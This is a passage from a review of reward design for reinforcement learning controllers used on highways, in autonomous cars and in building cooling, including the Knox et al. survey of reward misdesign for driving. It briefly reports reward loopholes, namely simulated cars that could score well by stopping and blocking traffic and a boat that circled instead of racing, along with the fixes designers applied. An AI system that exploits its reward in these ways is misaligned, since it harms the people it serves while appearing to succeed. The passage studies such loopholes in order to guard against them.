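| Westbound, all day | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Westbound, peak hours | 93.0% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| Eastbound, all day | 97.6% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Eastbound, peak hours | 86.5% | 11.7% | 1.8% |

The all-day figures overstate the network's performance, because the road is clear for much of the day and showing 70 is then an easy choice. In the eastbound peak, when the choice matters most, the rules changed more than one decision in eight. Even this count understates the help the network received, because it excludes the forbidden choices that the mask had already removed.

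When tests with live data revealed unsatisfactory behaviour, the engineers refined the mask and the rules instead of retraining the policy. This was quicker and made the requirements easy to check. But they did not change the reward, so a future controller trained on it would need the same rules.

The researchers also found that the choice of data can distort an evaluation. They counted a warning as successful if a sign showed 30 before a driver met traffic slower than that. The controller's warnings succeeded 98% of the time in data from the roadside sensors that fed it, but 88.6% of the time in data from a dense network of cameras. The earlier rule-based system scored 74.4% on the camera data. The ranking of the two systems is more informative than the 98% figure because both were measured with the same cameras.

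The effect on crashes is less certain. In the year after the variable limits began, there were 15.8 crashes a month while the signs showed reduced limits, down from 18.4 in the previous year at times when the system would have reduced them. At other times, crashes rose from 23.6 to 26.5 a month. Zhang and colleagues summarise this as a 26% reduction, apparently by adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise. Dividing the first after-to-before ratio by the second gives a reduction of about 24%. Total crashes hardly changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, although traffic grew by 6.6%.

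The learned controller ran for only the last three and a half months of that year, and the rule-based system ran before it. The crash figures therefore reflect variable speed limits in general and cannot show that reinforcement learning made the road safer.

### Cars that could save fuel by stopping

In November 2022, researchers drove 100 cars with learned controllers on the same highway to smooth stop-and-go waves. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls this the largest field test of its kind. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes the reward for one such controller designed for that highway.

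They wanted to reduce the fuel used by traffic as a whole. They rewarded gentle acceleration and low fuel use at each moment, averaged over the controlled car and the 24 cars behind it. But a stationary car uses little fuel per second, however much it uses per mile. A car could therefore score well on both terms by stopping and holding up everyone behind it, much as the simulated cars on Pan and colleagues' ramp did.

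Lichtlé and colleagues therefore added two terms:

r = −0.06E − 0.02a² − 0.6X − 0.005h/v

E is the average rate of fuel use and a is the car's acceleration. X is 1 if the gap to the car ahead is outside an allowed range and 0 otherwise. The last term penalizes a gap h that is large relative to the car's speed v. It applies only above a low speed and a minimum gap.

The third term is large. Leaving the allowed range lowers the reward by 0.6 at every step, while the hardest braking the controller can choose, 3 metres per second squared, lowers it by 0.18. The largest allowed gap for a stopped car is 120 metres, so if the car ahead continues at 20 metres per second, the stopped car leaves the range within 6 seconds. A separate rule then forces it to accelerate, and another makes it brake if a collision is less than 6 seconds away.

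The paper does not report whether a trained car had stopped in this way or whether the designers foresaw the problem. The remedy changed both the reward and the limits around the controller. A trade-off remained, because smoothing waves requires larger gaps, which reduce the number of vehicles the road carries. The reported fuel saving of more than 15%, with 4% of cars under control, comes from simulations of trips with many stop-and-go waves.

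### Cooling plants

Reinforcement learning has also controlled the cooling in two real buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* reports energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The controller had to learn partly from records of past operation, and the researchers list satisfying constraints and measuring the savings among their main difficulties.

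The design keeps comfort and safety largely out of the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the learner first rules out unsafe actions and then usually picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. The learner recommends settings, such as temperatures, for the plant's ordinary controls to follow. If no action is safe, those controls take over completely.

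This avoids deciding how much discomfort a unit of energy is worth. It also means that the savings come from the learner, limits and ordinary controls together, so they do not show what the energy objective would have done alone. The survey counts the two sites as live experiments, not as a lasting rollout. It also does not count the better-known cooling of Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public first-hand source.

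### Eight checks on rewards for driving

Published field trials usually come from teams with a working system to present, and companies have little reason to publish trials that went badly. Surveying published rewards avoids part of this bias, because reviewers can find faults that the designers did not notice.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen were all the researchers could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and six came from respected venues that specialise in driving. The researchers tried to reconstruct the whole task for ten papers, which typically required detailed correspondence with the papers' authors.

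They devised eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning. The examples in the last column apply the checks to controllers outside their survey.

| Check | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards a way of behaving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless | A guessed penalty for each phase change |
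| Wrong preferences | Ranks a worse trip above one that people agree is better | Mean speed, when blocking a ramp raises it |
| Wrong risk tolerance | Accepts more danger than people would | A crash penalty that is too small |
| Loopholes | Encourages the bad behaviour that trained policies show | The boat that circled instead of racing |
| Missing outcomes | Leaves out something people want | A queue reward that ignores pedestrians |
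| Redundancy | Counts the same outcome more than once | Queue, delay and waiting in *IntelliLight* |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward until the learner did better | Weights chosen by a coarse search |
| Incomplete description | Leaves out details such as the discount factor or time step | "Waiting time" with no definition |

For the risk check, suppose a reward gives 10 points for a completed trip, −90 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. If the probability of a crash is p, the expected reward for driving is 10(1 − p) − 90p, which is zero at p = 0.1. This reward would therefore favour driving even if nearly one trip in ten ended in a crash. For it to favour driving only when no more than one trip in a million ends in a crash, the crash penalty would have to be about 10 million points.

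Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. The shaped rewards encouraged behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or not changing lanes. Each is usually sensible but sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Knox and colleagues found that most, and often all, of the rewards failed the tests in the first three checks.

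A switching penalty for a traffic signal resembles the lane-change penalty. Knox and colleagues advise designers to reward outcomes, not ways of achieving them, which supports basing the switching penalty on measured fuel use or wear. They also advise keeping any shaping separate from the true reward and reporting both totals. Readers could then see whether a steadier signal made journeys longer.

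The survey examined the rewards but not the harm they caused. A reward can fail a check because of a choice that a trained car never faces, and such a fault may do no harm. The 19 papers also date from 2021 or earlier. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise finds that researchers pay too little attention to designing rewards for driving, but it draws on the earlier survey, so its support is not fully independent.

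### Testing on the traffic used in training

Reviews of signal control, such as the one by Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, have focused more on which rewards researchers use and how they test than on whether the rewards are sound. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) reviews the obstacles to deploying reinforcement learning controllers on real streets.

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* that many studies train and test a controller on the same traffic. They cite four examples, and a fifth study that varied the amount of traffic but not the share of vehicles turning. They name only two that tested robustness more explicitly, both with limited variation or simplified signals. These studies are examples, not a count of the whole field. They also object that many studies compare a learned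 controller with fixed timing, even though many real signals already respond to traffic.

Their own experiment shows why the first complaint matters. They simulated a junction with eight phases, minimum green times and a mask, and rewarded low delay. The learned controller cut average delay by 11 to 32%, depending on the movement, compared with a well-tuned signal that responds to traffic. When trained on one pattern of trips, it coped with similar patterns but got worse on very different ones. Training on varied patterns largely solved the problem.

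The reward was the same in both cases, so the controller did poorly on unfamiliar traffic because of what it had learned, not because the reward favored the wrong policy. Training on more varied traffic would be a better remedy than adding a penalty to the reward, though an engineer who saw such a controller misbehave on the street might blame the reward and add one.
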